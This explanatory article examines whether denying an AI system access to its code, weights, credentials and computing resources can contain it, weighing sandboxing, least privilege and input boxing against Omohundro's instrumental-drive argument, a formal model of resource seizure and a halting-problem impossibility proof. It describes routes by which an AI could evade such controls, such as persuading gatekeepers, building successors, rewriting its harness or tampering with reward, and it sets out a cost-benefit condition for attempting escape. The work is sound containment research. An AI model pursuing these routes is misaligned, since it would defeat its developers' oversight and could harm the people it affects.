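# Withholding Code and Resources from an AI System: Whether It Works as Containment

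## What can be withheld from an AI system, and how that compares with withholding a prize

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software made up of programs and stored numbers, and it runs on physical computers. One proposal for keeping such a system safe is never to give it access to its own code, meaning those programs and numbers, or to the resources it needs to act or grow, such as computing power, network access, credentials, money and data. The reasoning is that a system that cannot reach its own code cannot rewrite itself, and one that cannot obtain resources cannot grow, so a system denied both stays about as capable as its developers made it.

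The proposal responds to the worry that a system will change its own code, which is called self-modification. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, an essay on research into artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability at most mental tasks), says runaway self-improvement would require both the ability to modify code and resources such as time, data and hardware. Without either one, the process should stall. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, single out self-modification as something to monitor and control because each improvement could help a system find the next one. A simpler fear is that a system that can edit its source code will delete whatever constraints its makers wrote into it. *Ghosts in the Machine*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, reports this as one of the most common first reactions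 to the subject, then disputes it. In *Unchangeable code possible*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a participant asked whether developers could make the code unchangeable.

Withholding code and resources is a form of capability control, which means making a system safe by limiting what it can do rather than shaping what it aims at. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith writes that an AI's options depend on its skills and its environment, and that developers can work on either without changing its motivations. Access restrictions, which keep a system from reading, changing or using something, act on the environment. Carlsmith compares them to the bars of a prison and oversight to the guards. Restricting a system's access to its own code is a slightly odd case, because it acts on the environment in order to keep the system's skills at their current level. Whether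 access restrictions are enough when a system's motivations are wrong is disputed, mainly because of Steve Omohundro's claim, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would by default have reason to acquire computing power and other resources.

### The parts of a present-day system

A current chatbot or coding assistant is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that a model can request the use of a tool, but the harness has to carry it out. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop that runs the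 model and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The broader sense, in which the harness is everything apart from the model, is more convenient for discussing access. According to LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, the harness determines, among other things, where an agent runs, which tools it has and what it can access.

Four further things matter for the proposal: the code that trains the model, the hardware, the credentials that open other systems, and the reward, which is the score that training uses to strengthen some behaviours over others. Reading any of these has different consequences from changing it.

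| Part | What reading it would allow | What changing it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copying the model and running the copy on any machine powerful enough | Altering skills or aims directly, including any caution that training put there |
| Harness | Learning which actions the operator records, permits or blocks | Adding tools, rewriting the instructions, lifting limits on how long the system runs |
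| Training code | Learning how to produce a comparable model | Shaping the next version of the model |
| Hardware | Learning which machines exist and how they connect | Gaining computing power, or leaving something behind that survives a restart |
| Credentials | Acting in someone else's name wherever the credential works | Widening the system's own permissions, or shutting other users out |
| Reward | Learning what the scorer counts, and so how to score well without doing the task | Making training strengthen whatever the system happened to do |

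Security specialists worry most about the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, warned that an attacker who obtained them would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Clinton, the head of information security at the AI company Anthropic, described spending perhaps half the working week thinking about how to protect "that one file". Both sources were concerned with human thieves. A model that obtained its own weights would have just as complete a copy as a thief would, but it would still need hardware to run it.

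A model can run on its weights without being able to read them, much as a person thinks with neurons without being able to inspect them. The serving software loads the weights and does the arithmetic, while the model only receives and returns text. Ordinary deployment therefore already withholds the weights. The harness is harder to withhold from a coding agent, which reads and edits files as part of its work, because some of those files may hold its own instructions. A system that rewrites those instructions has changed part of its own code. Hugging Face points out that changing the instructions, tools or stored memories around a model can shift its behaviour a great deal, even if the weights stay the same.

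The parts also depend on one another. The trainer uses reward to update the weights, so a system that can influence the reward can slowly and indirectly influence the weights. A credential may give access to the server that holds the training code. An operator who locks up the weights but leaves the reward or such a credential within the system's reach has therefore withheld less than it seems.

### Secrecy, locking and absence

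"Hiding" code from an AI system can mean secrecy, locking or absence. Secrecy means that the system lacks information about the code's existence or location. Holiday photographs shared through an unlisted web address are protected by secrecy, since anyone who learns the address can see them. Locking means that the system has this information but lacks permission to access the code. For example, an employee can see the payroll folder on the office network but is refused access when they try to open it. Absence means that the code is nowhere within the system's reach. Even a skilled thief cannot get the payroll file from a laptop that has never held it.

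Computer security has long distrusted secrecy as a main defence. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that is still a standard reference, allows that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" may provide some protection. But its principle of open design holds that a mechanism should depend on specific keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on the ignorance of attackers. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it. Ignorance also added little security in the first version of Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, where the AI ran inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach, without being aware of it. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company later moved the loop that runs the model outside the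 sandbox for reliability and kept only code execution inside. It reports minimal effect on security, because the sandbox still enforced the same limits on files and network access.

One reply in *Unchangeable code possible* notes that companies often run services on code that cannot change and store the changing data elsewhere, but that AI makes this harder because the barrier between code and data is weaker. Access can also be restricted in part. Cowork lets a user open a folder to the system for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion. The weakness of partial permissions is that someone has to judge what the system could do with them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* objects that giving an AI narrowly limited credentials relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with them, while models keep getting more capable.

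The company's solution was to keep credentials out of the sandbox where the model's code runs. When the model needs an outside service, an intermediary program fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so the model can use the service without ever holding the credential. The credential is absent from the sandbox, but for the intermediary it is only locked up, so calling something absent always requires specifying where it is absent from. The weights are the clearest example. They have to be in the memory of the machine that runs the model, so an operator can keep them away from the model's tools but cannot keep them off the machine.

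Cutting the network connection is the most familiar way to withhold resources from an AI system, but it removes only the network. Babcock and colleagues note that disconnecting a machine does not protect the integrity of the tests that researchers run on a system, the monitoring, or the hardware itself. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a more extreme case in which the computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is allowed near them. It concludes that such an AI would be "safe, but useless".

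### Confinement and least privilege

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an earlier version of this problem, involving a borrowed program rather than an AI. A customer runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. Lampson assumed that methods already existed to stop the service from reading or changing anything the customer had not given it access to. But the service needs some of the data to do its job, and it may pass that data on to its owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks, which, unlike wrong answers, generally leave the customer no evidence.

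In Lampson's examples, a service could leak a customer's data by leaving it in a file for the service's owner to collect or by sending the owner a message. It could also encode information in its bill, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of bills can cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not easily to zero. The service might even vary how heavily it loads a shared machine, for another program to observe. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical" because programs depend on the operating system for almost everything they do. A workable rule is that any program the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, but argued that a trustworthy supervising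 program was possible, and that the customer can cap how much passes through a channel that is too burdensome to block. Egress controls, which limit what data may leave an environment, where it may go and how fast, take the same approach.

Confinement limits what a program can send out, while the proposal limits what the AI system can reach. Both matter for the weights, because a system that could read them but not send them anywhere would have a copy and nowhere to run it. Lampson's rules also depend on the program keeping nothing between calls. A bare model has no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face, but the harness is designed to store memories outside the model and feed them back in later sessions, so the condition no longer holds.

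Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their example, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so the police have to request the list from someone at the right level of management. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the list of programs to check when something goes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder also held that the default should be no access, because a mistake in granting permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in forbidding access tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed.

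Least privilege is close to the proposal but weaker in one respect, because it allows access that a job requires, while the proposal never allows it. An AI that schedules meetings does not need its own training code, so both rules would withhold that code. If the job is to improve AI models, least privilege allows access to the training code and the proposal forbids it, so anyone who holds to the proposal has to give up the job. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings, for use when no one knows how to build a system without flaws, and did not offer them as guarantees.

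### The comparison with a prize

The organisers of a contest can keep the prize from the contestants by locking it in a room, without persuading anyone to stop wanting it. Much of the appeal of treating an AI the same way is that the lock is supposed to work whatever the system aims at. Saltzer and Schroeder used a similar picture of diamonds in a vault, behind a wall with a door and a guard who can tell which visitors have permission to enter.

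Unlike a stolen prize, a copied file stays where it was. A contestant can compete without the prize, but an AI system needs computing power and data to do any work, so its operator has to ration those resources and cannot simply lock them away. Withholding a prize works if the holder knows where it is and can guard it, no substitute exists, and nobody hands it over. The comparison is useful because the same conditions can be checked for anything withheld from an AI system.

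- Does the developer know where everything is? A developer can gather weights on secured servers, as a later RAND report observes, but the insights behind training are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The same goes for the harness, the credentials and any backup copies: the developer can lock up only what it has located.

- Can the developer guard it? The guard at a contest faces people of roughly known abilities. An AI developer has to build the wall for a system whose abilities may be uncertain, and which may be more capable than the systems on which the developer tested the wall.

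- Is there a substitute? A contestant who cannot reach the car on the stage does not win it by finding another car. A program may have no such difficulty. Rented computing power might serve as well as the developer's own, and a successor, a separate system that an AI builds or trains to pursue the same ends, might serve as well as a rewritten version of itself.

- Will anybody hand it over? To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever open a certain file, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, one must also ask whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on up. With an AI system the chain ends at gatekeepers, the people who can grant it access that it does not have. Requiring two of them to agree, each with a separate key, guards against a single lapse or deception. It does not help if both come to think that granting the access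 is a good idea.

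## The case for never giving a system access to its own code

In a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, a participant described a hypothetical AI that could write programs but never alter its own code. It has a thinking part that tries to answer questions, a belief store that holds its conclusions, and a decision part that picks one option from a set it is given. That set never includes changing the AI's code, or changing its beliefs in ways the developers have not approved.

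Another participant objected that an AI is just code, so any AI that can write code can modify itself. The proposer replied that self-modification also requires the ability to "replace parts of itself with that code", and that the design removes only this ability. If the thinking part writes a program, the program goes into the belief store and doesn't change the system unless somebody or something installs it in place of the program that is running. Installing is an action, and the decision part can take only the actions on its list. Many companies separate the two powers in the same way, where a programmer writes changes to the payment software and a colleague with different permissions installs them.

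The condition about beliefs is there because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as on code. Suppose the decision part rejects any option that, according to the system's beliefs, would injure someone. If the system could write anything into its belief store, it could record that a dangerous option was harmless, and the decision part would then choose that option even though its code hadn't changed. But a system has to change its beliefs to learn, so the developers would need a way to tell approved changes from unapproved ones.

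The proposer accepted that an AI outside its box could find another computer and load new code onto it, and that this would amount to self-modification. The design assumed that developers would make the AI safe before letting it out. A common reply is that a system barred from changing itself can write a new AI instead. This reply is therefore strongest when the system has somewhere to run the new AI.

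Present-day systems have a rough equivalent of the list of options. A model can call only the tools its harness provides, so an operator can leave out any tool that edits the harness. This is straightforward for an assistant with five narrow tools but much harder for a coding agent with a tool that runs any command, because nobody can list everything that tool could be used to do.

### Fixed programs, fixed chips and code that cannot be copied

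Another LessWrong participant asked why anyone would want an AI to modify itself at all. Self-modifying programs are hard to reason about, a clumsy change would probably break the system, and a malicious system could remove its own safety features. The participant proposed an AI that could neither make arbitrary changes to its source code nor behave exactly like an arbitrary program. The second restriction rules out a system that leaves its code alone but simulates a different program and does whatever that program would do.

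The proposer compared the AI to a web page. A page can carry out any calculation, and could even simulate a complete browser inside its own window, but it cannot replace the browser that displays it unless someone has allowed it to start programs on the computer. Critics answered that phishing works and that web pages already persuade people to install programs. The proposer thought trained researchers would be harder to fool than the public.

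Such an AI would get better at its work by improving its data, which could include reasoning methods. A filter would check each new method, much as proof-checking software rejects invalid steps. It might accept "if P is at least 90% likely, estimate Q on the assumption that P is true" and reject "set the probability of P to zero". The main reply was that a system must write code that it later thinks with if it is to learn as people do. Someone would then have to judge whether each new piece was safe in combination with all the others. That problem is similar to securing a web browser, which needs constant repairs, but harder.

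Present-day models partly support the case for withholding a system's code. They do difficult work with weights that stay fixed while they run, so a system does not have to rewrite itself to be useful. But they also keep notes and instructions between sessions, which work like a store of reasoning methods with no reliable filter.

A more physical version of the idea is to build the first human-level systems from chips whose circuits the manufacturer fixes permanently. The machines would have no wireless or network connections. They would carry tamper switches, a transmitter that reports on them and that they cannot control, and a power cell that people have to replace. The argument for this design is that an AI could know how it was built without being able to change itself. A neuroscientist may know which chemical changes would improve memory but cannot bring them about by thinking. Similarly,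 an AI that found its own blueprints online would need a chip factory to use them, and its monitors would notice if it tried to take one over. One critic asked why it would need a factory when it could write a software copy of itself for ordinary computers. The design therefore works only as well as the accompanying restriction on computing power.

Someone else suggested code that an AI could run on but not copy, as people can pass on their ideas but not the brains that produced them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it, would make the code unreadable but not prevent copying, so another mechanism would be needed to ensure that only one copy ran. According to the most detailed reply, this would help a little. A system below human level might grow by copying itself many times or by retraining its own weights, so blocking both could delay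 it. The benefit would depend on the system spending a significant time at that level, on its having no other route it preferred, and on people doing something useful with the delay.

A milder proposal would let an AI modify most of itself but protect part of the code with a hard barrier, in particular whatever handles its reward. Its author had in mind people who damage their lives by using drugs to act directly on the brain's reward system.

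### Arguments in the rule's favour

The rule requires little that engineers do not already do. Companies run many services on unchangeable code, and they build each new version separately before swapping it in. An AI company could treat its harness and weights the same way.

Withholding code alone may also be enough. If runaway self-improvement requires code, data, hardware and time together, as *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* maintains, a developer can focus on whichever is easiest to guard. Time is hard to withhold from a system in daily use, and data is hard to withhold from one that reads the web. Training code is easier to guard because it sits on a small number of servers that the developer controls. This reasoning holds only if the withheld resource has no substitute, and published research is at least a partial substitute for training code.

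A developer can also set up the restrictions while a system is still too weak to get past them, which avoids having to take access away from a system that already has it. The person who proposed the fixed chips wanted to use this early period to gain experience and to see whether the machines showed any tendency to go rogue. Starting early makes the restrictions easier to put in place but no stronger, and they would still have to hold against later, more capable versions.

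The rule's biggest attraction is probably that developers can apply it without knowing what the system wants. File permissions block attempts to overwrite the training code whatever the motive, and an engineer can test them in an afternoon by trying to overwrite it. No comparable test exists for a system's goals. The rule also makes other tests more informative, because an AI that cannot change is still the one developers tested last month. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says that if a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, can keep improving itself, its makers will have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity".

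Some scientists support a version of this rule. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings at which researchers from several countries discuss the dangers of AI. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid an AI to copy itself or improve its own abilities "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which a rule about a system's own code would miss. But it is less strict than never giving a system access to its code, because people may approve exceptions. Developers would be responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the red line.

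### How far an agent can get without information

Some LessWrong contributors have proposed input boxing, which limits what a system can know, whereas most access restrictions limit what it can do. They argue that an agent can steer its surroundings only as far as it has information about them, and that greater intelligence cannot make up for missing information.

The mathematics comes from the theory of control. A heater on a timer acts without checking the temperature, which engineers call open-loop control. A thermostat measures the temperature and responds to it, which is closed-loop control. In both cases, controlling something means making its final state less uncertain. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure this uncertainty by entropy, which they define as

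H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the system X is in state x. The result is a number of bits. A system with two equally likely states has one bit of entropy, one with four has two bits, and one with 2^n has n bits. Their main theorem is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left-hand side is the reduction in entropy a controller achieves when it can observe the system. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without observing it. I(X;C) is the mutual information, the number of bits the controller C has learned about X. Each bit of observation therefore gives at most one extra bit of control.

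In Touchette and Lloyd's example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the two states are equally likely and the controller cannot observe the state, neither action reduces the uncertainty about the final state, so ΔH(open) is zero. If the controller can observe the state, it gains one bit of information and can flip the system only when it is in state 1, so the system always ends in state 0. This removes one bit of uncertainty, the most the theorem allows.

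Proponents of input boxing apply this to an AI by adding up the information it has. The AI starts with what it learned in training, gains more through its inputs, and uses some up as it acts. If the total is less than the simplest escape requires, the AI cannot escape. The proponents assume that the AI draws every possible conclusion from its information, so a more intelligent AI would do no better.

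The theorem is sound, but it offers less protection than this suggests, partly because of the open-loop term. Suppose the controller in the example had a reset button that always produced state 0. It could remove the full bit of uncertainty without measuring the state. Touchette and Lloyd point out that their controller needs information only because its permitted actions never merge two states into one. Similarly, an AI with permission to delete every file on a server could do so with almost no information about them. An operator therefore has to limit the AI's actions as well as its information.

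The bound is also measured in bits, which don't reflect the consequences of a choice. Choosing between two doors takes one bit, whether the correct one leads to a cupboard or to the street. Input boxing includes no method for calculating how many bits an escape would take, and the number might be small.

Repeated actions loosen the limit further. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single action, and a working AI takes thousands. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that over a series of steps only new information reduces the entropy further, so measuring the same thing twice gains nothing. But an agent that learns ten new bits at each step has learned a thousand after a hundred steps, so a box has to limit the total information the agent learns.

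A related conjecture was that N extra bits of observation allow at most N extra bits of optimisation, roughly the degree to which an agent can push the world towards outcomes it prefers. Its author abandoned it after finding a counterexample in which a short password unlocks a long message, so a few bits of observation give the agent a great deal of power. Defenders of input boxing reply that the password helps only by giving access to more information, which the box is supposed to withhold. This saves the argument, but the box again depends on an ordinary lock around whatever the password would open.

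The practical difficulty is keeping information from the system. Proponents acknowledge that even a low-resolution camera might pick up traces of nearby voices through vibration. A present-day language model poses a more serious problem, because it has read an enormous amount about computers, security and people before anyone tries to contain it.

### Secrets that can be worked out and secrets that cannot

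Ignorance gives strong protection in one kind of case. Suppose a developer encrypts a file with a random 128-bit key, and an agent knows b of the bits. The unknown bits leave 2^(128−b) equally likely keys, so the agent's chance of guessing the right one in a single try is 2^−(128−b). That chance is about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 if the agent knows none of the bits, about one in a million if it knows 108, and one in two if it knows 127.

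Intelligence does not appear in this formula because reasoning helps only when some possibilities fit the evidence better than others, and here every remaining key fits it equally well. The chance of success does rise in proportion to the number of attempts, so a key with 20 unknown bits is safe behind a login page that allows ten attempts but useless against a computer that can check a million keys a second. The formula applies only if the developer generated the key at random and the agent has to guess it. An agent doesn't have to guess if it finds the key in a file or a flaw in the software that checks the key.

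The location of a file is a different kind of secret, because a model may be able to guess it. Suppose a server has 1,000 folders in which a developer might keep the training code. If all were equally likely, the uncertainty would be about 10 bits and a first guess would succeed one time in a thousand. But developers follow conventions, and a model trained on a lot of public code has learned them. If nine developers in ten use the same folder, the uncertainty falls to about 1.5 bits, and the model's first guess succeeds 90% of the time, even though it has observed nothing on this server.

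A software design is even easier to work out, because a capable engineer can reason backwards from the job it has to do. The result also doesn't have to match the original exactly. An AI that wanted a more capable successor could use any weights that worked, even though nobody could guess the billions of numbers in a particular model's weights.

Secrecy therefore works best for random secrets such as passwords, access tokens and encryption keys, and poorly for anything that follows a convention or serves a known purpose. A developer can partly exploit this by encrypting the weights, which makes the file unreadable without a key that nobody can infer. The weights are less protected while the model is running, because the machine that runs it ordinarily has to decrypt them first.

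### Putting containment first

Some people think boxing an AI is easier than critics suppose. One LessWrong post argues that developers could sandbox an arbitrarily powerful AI with little or no loss of performance. The sandbox would have no clock, network access or source of randomness, so the only information to reach the AI would be the data its developers chose. Stray hardware faults would still occur, but they are random, and the post argues nothing can learn from random data. The developers would supply only scientific and mathematical problems that reveal as little as possible about people. The post borrows the example of data that would be just as likely if octopus-like minds had built the AI in a universe where atoms behaved differently.

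The main objection was that an AI kept so ignorant would lose most of its uses. To design a faster computer chip, for example, it would need to know in detail how current factories work. A rival's unboxed AI could design the chip and also buy land for a new factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The post's author conceded that this might be a serious problem, but still wanted experiments to find out how much a boxed AI could do. Other critics doubted that the method could work for any system that includes a language model, because human writing carries so much implicit information. If they are right, the method would fail for nearly all of today's leading systems.

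A later post argued that containment should take immediate priority over alignment, the attempt to give an AI the right goals, because partial success is worth more in containment. A box that holds for only two years still gives two years of protection, while an AI whose goals are almost right could still cause a catastrophe. The post conceded that a contained AI could not take a full part in science or practical decisions, and that companies would probably not accept this loss unless governments made them. The most experienced critic, who had once designed a many-layered box for an AI, thought most of the ideas in that design would no longer work, now that models run as many simultaneous chats and anyone can download the weights of some of them.

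Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is the best-known supporter of this order of priorities in the industry. According to LatestLY, he thinks safety and containment should come before full alignment. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that developers will have to give up some capability for people to remain in control.

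Even so, Suleyman does not support the strict rule. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he said that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI helps build better versions of itself, would bring performance gains, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". A company that gave up RSI would forgo what he expects to be a main source of progress.

Microsoft has since written a narrower restriction. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published in draft that September, would require its models to stay within the scope that people have approved. It would also forbid them to hide or tamper with their reasoning or code, as Jeong (2026) reported for the South Korean news site iNews24. A rule about conduct protects the code only if the model obeys it or something else stops the model from breaking it. In an interview at the end of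 November 2026, Suleyman said, "If we can't align it we should not build it," according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

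## The case that goals matter more than barriers

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, considered almost exactly this proposal in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He asked whether people could stop a system from improving itself by locking up its hardware and not telling it how to reach its own machine code. He rejected the idea because such obstacles only give an intelligent system another problem to solve on the way to its goal.

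Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve some goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. More efficient algorithms would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to change its own software. It also has reasons to stay switched on and to get more computing power, although nobody programmed it to value either. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they help achieve almost any final goal.

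If the operators block access to the code, the robot still has a reason to make the change, so it will look for another way. Omohundro suggests that it might defeat the protective software, persuade a person to make the change, or build a second system to do the improved calculation. The operators can close each route they think of, but this leads to an arms race in which the robot needs only one route they failed to anticipate. In the talk, Omohundro called the attempt to prevent self-improvement "really a hopeless task".

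Benson-Tilsen and Soares also point out that someone playing against a far stronger chess program can't predict its next move but can be confident of losing. By the same reasoning, an operator who can't think of any way past a barrier may still have good reason to expect a much more capable system to find one.

A motive for getting past a barrier doesn't guarantee success, or even an attempt. In an essay on the site Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro describes the drives as economic, meaning that a system can ignore them but pays a cost for doing so. Getting past a barrier has costs as well, so an attempt is worthwhile only if

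p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G is what the system would gain, and C is what the attempt would cost, including the consequences if somebody notices. If G is 1,000 and p is 1%, the expected gain is 10, so the attempt is worthwhile if it costs less than 10. A better barrier that cuts p to 0.1% reduces the expected gain to 1. Barriers can therefore deter a system as well as stop it. But if failed attempts cost nothing, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Shaping goals works on G instead, by giving the system aims that getting past the barrier would not serve.

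### A model of an agent taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned part of Omohundro's informal argument, mainly the claim about resources, into mathematics. Their model is a universe of n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action and the current state together determine the region's next state. The agent also divides a set of resources among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can include technologies as well as energy and matter.

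The agent's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. It is the sum of the utilities of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the state of region i. Only the final state counts. Out of all the strategies its resources allow, the agent picks one with the highest final utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region, so anything it does there is for the sake of the other regions.

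The main theorem is about a region i whose state does not affect the agent's utility. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking any resources from region i. Suppose region i offers what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. If the agent could use those new resources to get more than u from the other regions, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from region i. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from region i gets at most u from the other regions, while one that uses the cheap lunch gets more, and region i contributes the same utility either way.

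This example uses the rules of a toy universe from the paper and has two regions, A and B, each a row of four symbols. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. It starts with no energy and gets one point for each 1 in region A. Region A is 0000. Region B is 1010, which is how its residents want it, and the agent is indifferent to B.

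If the agent leaves B alone, it has to burn two of A's symbols to change the other two into 1s, so u is 2. If it burns all four symbols in B, it can change all of A into 1s and score 4. Since 4 is more than 2, the theorem applies, and in this case every optimal strategy burns the whole of B.

Making the agent care about B helps less than one might hope. Suppose it also gets w points for each 1 in B.

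| Points for each 1 in B | Final state of A | Final state of B | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| w below ½ | Four 1s | XXXX | 4 |
| w between ½ and 1 | Three 1s and an X | 1X1X | 3 + 2w |
| w above 1 | One 1 and three Xs | 1111 | 1 + 4w |

The arrangement the people want, 1010, doesn't survive at any of these values. The agent uses B as fuel if it cares a little about it, and rearranges B to suit itself if it cares a lot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a general version of the theorem for agents that care a little. If the utility of region i can vary by at most Δ, the agent will still extract resources from it whenever they would bring more than u + Δ elsewhere. In the example Δ is 4w, so the condition is 4 > 2 + 4w, which holds when w is below ½, as in the first row of the table.

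The model can represent a barrier as a limit on the agent's actions. For example, the agent's actions in B might have no effect until it holds a certain credential. If the agent can get the credential and would gain more than it gives up, it will do so, as Omohundro predicted. If it can't get the credential, it can't burn B, and B stays at 1010. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether barriers hold. It describes what a powerful agent would do, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's words, "assuming it could find some way to do it".

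The result also assumes that the agent always maximises one fixed utility function and knows the outcome of every action, which would require a real system to be nearly omniscient. The agent must gain more resources than it uses in taking them, and resistance from the people in B would make this condition harder to meet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also place the agent outside the universe it acts on, and they admit that this makes self-preservation and gains in intelligence awkward to represent. Their theorem therefore supports the claim about resources better than the claim that systems will try to change their own code.

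Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several critics. The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful systems would leave people alone. In the model, abundance elsewhere protects region B only if the agent can already achieve everything it values without B, or if stripping B takes more resources than it yields. They doubt that the Earth would meet the second condition, since each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. Mark Waser argued that cooperation is itself an instrumental goal. In the model, this holds only while trade brings the agent more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that developers should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them goals that make them treat people well.

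### From the halting problem to containment

Another argument against relying on barriers comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because no program can correctly decide in every case whether another program will harm people.

Their proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts, so the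 entry for that book will be wrong. A program can do the same to any procedure meant to predict whether it will finish.

Alfonseca and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Suppose there were a checker, Harm(R, D), that always answered correctly whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
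3. Running T is harmless in itself, because it is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T finishes, and does no harm if T runs forever.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T finishes. If the answer is no, T never does.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could have been any program and any input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

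For example, T could search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. The checker would then have to settle the conjecture to decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A strategy that never made a mistake with such a machine would need a checker that could always tell whether a program will cause harm, and no such checker can exist.

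### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers work with particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have verified that an operating system correctly implements its design, and CSER argues that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subprograms. *Rice's Theorem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an even simpler exception: one can find out whether a program finishes within five steps by running it for five steps.

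Alfonseca and colleagues accept some of this. They write that a checker's error rate could at best be made arbitrarily small, but never zero. In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they observe that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are confident in them for practical purposes, but they doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They also think that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that nobody could restrict a superintelligence that much and still use it against epidemics or climate change.

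Another limit is the definition of containment as a strategy that blocks harmful actions and allows all others. Such a strategy has to predict harm, but an ordinary barrier doesn't. A machine with no network connection cannot send any messages, so nobody needs to work out which ones would have been harmful. The barrier blocks harmless messages too, which makes the machine less useful but doesn't require anyone to solve the halting problem. Similarly, a lock on the weights can block every request from the system, so nobody has to judge what each request is for.

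A barrier can be more selective and still avoid predictions about the system's future behaviour. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that checks each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a safe default. The filter works with any model that is certain to finish its calculation, which includes ordinary neural networks. The paper notes that a model running in a loop as an agent might never finish, but a limit on the number of steps solves this. The main difficulty is that somebody has to write a rule for which outputs are acceptable. A rule that judges outputs one at a time could also miss harm that several of them cause together.

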